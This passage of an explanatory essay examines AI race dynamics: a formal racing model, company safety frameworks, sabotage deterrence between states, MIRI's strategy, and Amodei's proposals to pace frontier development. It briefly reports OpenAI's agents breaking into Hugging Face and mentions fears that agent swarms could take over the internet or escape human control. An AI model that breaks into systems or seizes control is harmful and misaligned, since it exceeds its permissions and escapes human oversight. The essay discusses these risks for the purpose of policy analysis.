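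If the low-tax thesis is correct, developers should pass such tests after a few months, later models should take about as long as earlier ones or less, and serious surprises after release should become rarer. If MIRI is right, either the delay will grow with each generation of models, or developers will pass their tests on time and then discover dangerous behavior that the tests missed. One short delay is consistent with both patterns, because a six-week delay that doubled with every generation would reach almost two years after four doublings.

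Anthropic's decision in January could be an early example. If the company starts pretraining on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless they can see what standard it met. If it waits longer because its model's alignment still isn't good enough, that would be the first documented case of a leading developer delaying its next model for as long as the alignment work required.

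## Can one careful developer keep a lead, or must rivals slow down together?

When Anthropic postponed its next training run, its rivals gained at least six weeks on it unless they waited too. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". A developer that takes a precaution alone loses some of its lead. If all the leading developers take it together, the gaps between them stay about the same, so none of them needs a lead to take it.

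### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety rational teams would give up in order to win. In their model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so:

**score = *c* − *s***

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, however safe the other teams were.

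Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, which is then the rival's own chance of success. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake once *s* − *Δ* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which gives:

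**leader's safety = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1**

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, giving it just under a 40% chance of winning without a disaster. The rival does at least as well by losing, because it then has an 80% chance of getting half the value of a win, which is also worth 0.4.

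If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can't keep its safety at 0.8. The rival could win with a safety of almost 0.7, which is much better for it than the 0.4 it gets by losing. The leader would cut its safety to stay ahead, and the rival would cut its own in response, until the leader's safety had fallen to 0.2. The risk of disaster would then be 80%, although the teams are no more hostile than before.

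Complete safety lowers a project's score by one point, so a lead of 0.4 offsets 40% of that loss. At an enmity of 1, the leader takes exactly as much precaution as its lead can offset, as in MIRI's argument. At lower enmity it can take more, because the rival would rather lose to a safe project than win with a dangerous one.

### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more the result depends on ability and the less on taking risks. For *µ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

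| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, partly because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the two teams in a two-team race. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

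In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has less reason to. If hostility between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

This seems to contradict the worry that companies race harder when they can't see what a secret project is doing. But the teams in the model estimate their chances correctly, whereas a real company may overestimate the secret project's progress. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

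The model is also too optimistic in assuming that all teams agree about how dangerous a given level of safety is, though they cut corners even so. MIRI also fears rivals who think there is hardly any danger, and a large lead would not make them hold back. The model also ends when the first team finishes, so the winner needs no extra time to stop the others.

The model can also support Christiano's side. If alignment takes little extra work, complete safety sets a team back only slightly compared with the differences in ability between teams. This corresponds to a high *µ*, so the risk is low even without an agreement. If alignment takes a lot of extra work, the model supports the paper's remedies, such as merging projects, building trust, or agreeing not to undercut each other.

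### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is close to a merger, which in the model would turn two teams into one. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether another project was careful enough, and two companies that each consider themselves the safer one would both keep racing.

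Companies have since written rules that let them relax their safety requirements if a rival is less careful. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the third version, from February 2026, it said it would delay if it was clearly ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

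Anthropic's condition is close to MIRI's argument, since the company would wait only if it had a lead. The other two companies' conditions are harmless as long as every developer keeps to a high standard, but one careless developer would let them lower their own standards. In the racing model, safety falls because developers respond to each other in this way.

### Would rivals allow a long lead?

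A project that is far ahead may also have to worry about attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let another build superintelligence unopposed, because the leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state, or keep control, in which case it could dominate them.

A threatened state could secretly damage its rival's training runs, attack its computers or bomb its data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

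The threat of sabotage is a serious problem for anyone who wants a two-year lead. A foreign government might not notice a lead of three months, but it would most fear a project with enough time for a pivotal act. A careful project would also stay on the verge of superintelligence for months while it did its safety work, which would give saboteurs more time.

One reply is that sabotage requires good information, which may be hard to get. Companies can finish a model months before they release it, and an important advance may be an idea, which satellites can't photograph. The damage might not last, because an attack that destroys chips leaves any copies of the model elsewhere intact. Bombing a nuclear power's data centers could also start a war, so the threat may not be believable.

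These replies make sabotage less likely to stop a project for good, but an attack that delays the leader by six months still cancels a six-month lead. If the project hides to avoid attack, other governments can't check that it is being careful, and they may suspect it of seeking domination.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage is useful because it could discourage any state from trying to pull far ahead. To keep the threat from causing a war, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, reveal more about their data centers and build them far from cities. They think voluntary pauses by companies cannot change what governments want. Deterrence between states does little about a race between two companies in the same country.

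### How MIRI came to want a halt

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Around 2003 it gave up that assumption and turned to alignment, but it still expected to build a friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky explained why in a video posted in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

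Over the next few years, MIRI gave itself a smaller role. In 2013 it changed its mission to ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, and said it would build such an AI only "as necessary". By 2017 it hoped that some project, whether its own or not, would be careful enough and far enough ahead.

That project would also have needed a way to align its AGI. In 2017 MIRI started an engineering program to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and align more easily than neural networks. From 2018 it kept most new results private. In December 2020 Soares reported limited progress and said that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. At that point, a project with a two-year lead would still have had no method for aligning its AGI.

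In September 2021, before Yudkowsky had concluded that everyone should stop, someone asked him whether public fear could slow AI research. He doubted that a delay of three months or two years would help if nobody could solve alignment in that time. He also worried that officials would react to the fear by deciding that their own country must build AGI first.

In March 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI changed its strategy that year and announced the change in January 2024. Its top priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people know much more and can secure such systems. Communication came second and research third, because MIRI doubted that technical work would succeed in time.

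Other people who worry about AI changed their minds at about the same time. The writer Scott Alexander recalls in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) that until about 2023 most of them thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for a race. Then ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, and a pause began to look more achievable.

MIRI still thinks a careful project would be much slower than a reckless one. But it has given up hope that any project could get far enough ahead, or that a project with enough time would know what to do.

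### The proposals to slow down together

In an open letter of 28 July 2026 called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, rather than asking for a halt.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because AI systems were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before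 AI became critically dangerous and used it for alignment.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify it.

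Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but it can't take the others without its rivals. Amodei warned that some kinds of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

Turning the plan into law was not easy. In October, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a weak bill as a starting point.

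In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and control of the overall pace. To limit self-improvement, he suggested that a company that has trained a much more capable model should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

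Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen it later.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the effect of a 14-day wait for each generation of AI. He supposed that AI is six generations away from escaping human control and that all progress stops during each wait. Under these assumptions, the waits would add only 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, about the extra year or more that Amodei wants.

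In practice, the delay would be shorter because the company could keep using its older model. If it works at a constant speed with each model, then:

**delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − speed with the older model / speed with the new one)**

If researchers work half as fast with the older model, Anthropic's rule would add 42 days over six model generations, and the proposed law would add 180 to 270.

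A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Even a 42-day wait, as long as Anthropic's postponement, could lose the leader first place, and a 180-day wait would have been longer than any recent lead among American companies. If every company waits, their order need not change. Amodei can therefore think a 90-day wait is right for the industry and still be unwilling to adopt it alone, although that doesn't show that 14 days are enough.

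He rejects a complete stop or pause because he thinks it is infeasible, authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. He says Anthropic wants to show that careful development can succeed, so that other companies copy it, and denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits that this approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

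### Too strict, or much too weak?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. The November plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

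In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a similar concern about the first essay. He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei was sincere, Karpf did not want the industry to regulate itself.

Whether the plan would favor Anthropic depends on the rule. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law that worked the same way would slow the leader most, since a company catching up would not have to wait. Audits and risk assessments could have the opposite effect, because a small company may have to spend almost as much on them as a large one.

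Other critics worry more about China. According to Reuters, Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If China did not wait, a delay of 180 to 270 days would use up most or all of that lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down because they had fewer American advances to copy.

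Amodei shares this fear and wants to keep the export controls on chips. His plan therefore still needs a lead, but one that American companies share. Until China agreed to slow down too, they could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Häggström thinks the plan is much too weak. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can ever be right to build such a technology because others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

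### Should a careful company stop on its own?

Alexander wrote his essay against a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want careful companies to stop at once, and they want the companies' employees to resign and warn the public, even if the race goes on without them. Alexander also wants a global pause. But if nobody can get one, he wants the careful companies to be in front and follow a version of Plan C together, using their joint lead to work on alignment.

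Suppose careful company A is 3 months ahead of careful company B, which is 4 months ahead of a careless company. If A stops alone, B overtakes it after 3 months. If both stop, the careless company needs 4 months to catch up with B and 7 to catch up with A, so A can use its whole lead over the company it is worried about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He adds that he and Alexander disagree less in practice than it may seem.

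Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan to race first and be careful later. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he argues that supporters of this plan end up building dangerous AI as fast as they can, as do people with the more openly nationalist view that America should win the AI race because it is the good side.

The plan also fails if the lead is gone by the time the company wants to use it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is following roughly this plan, despite Amodei's denial, and expects it to have less than a month of lead to use. That would be too short for one three-month round of testing and repair.

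In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a more limited unilateral pause, in which a leading company announces a halt to its capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the other companies did not follow, it would start training again. The company would risk a limited part of its lead to test the assumption in MIRI's argument that rivals would not wait.

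Alexander would prefer companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is always easier to get than a pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if every leading company let them in. Anthropic has begun to work with them, and the White House has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry.
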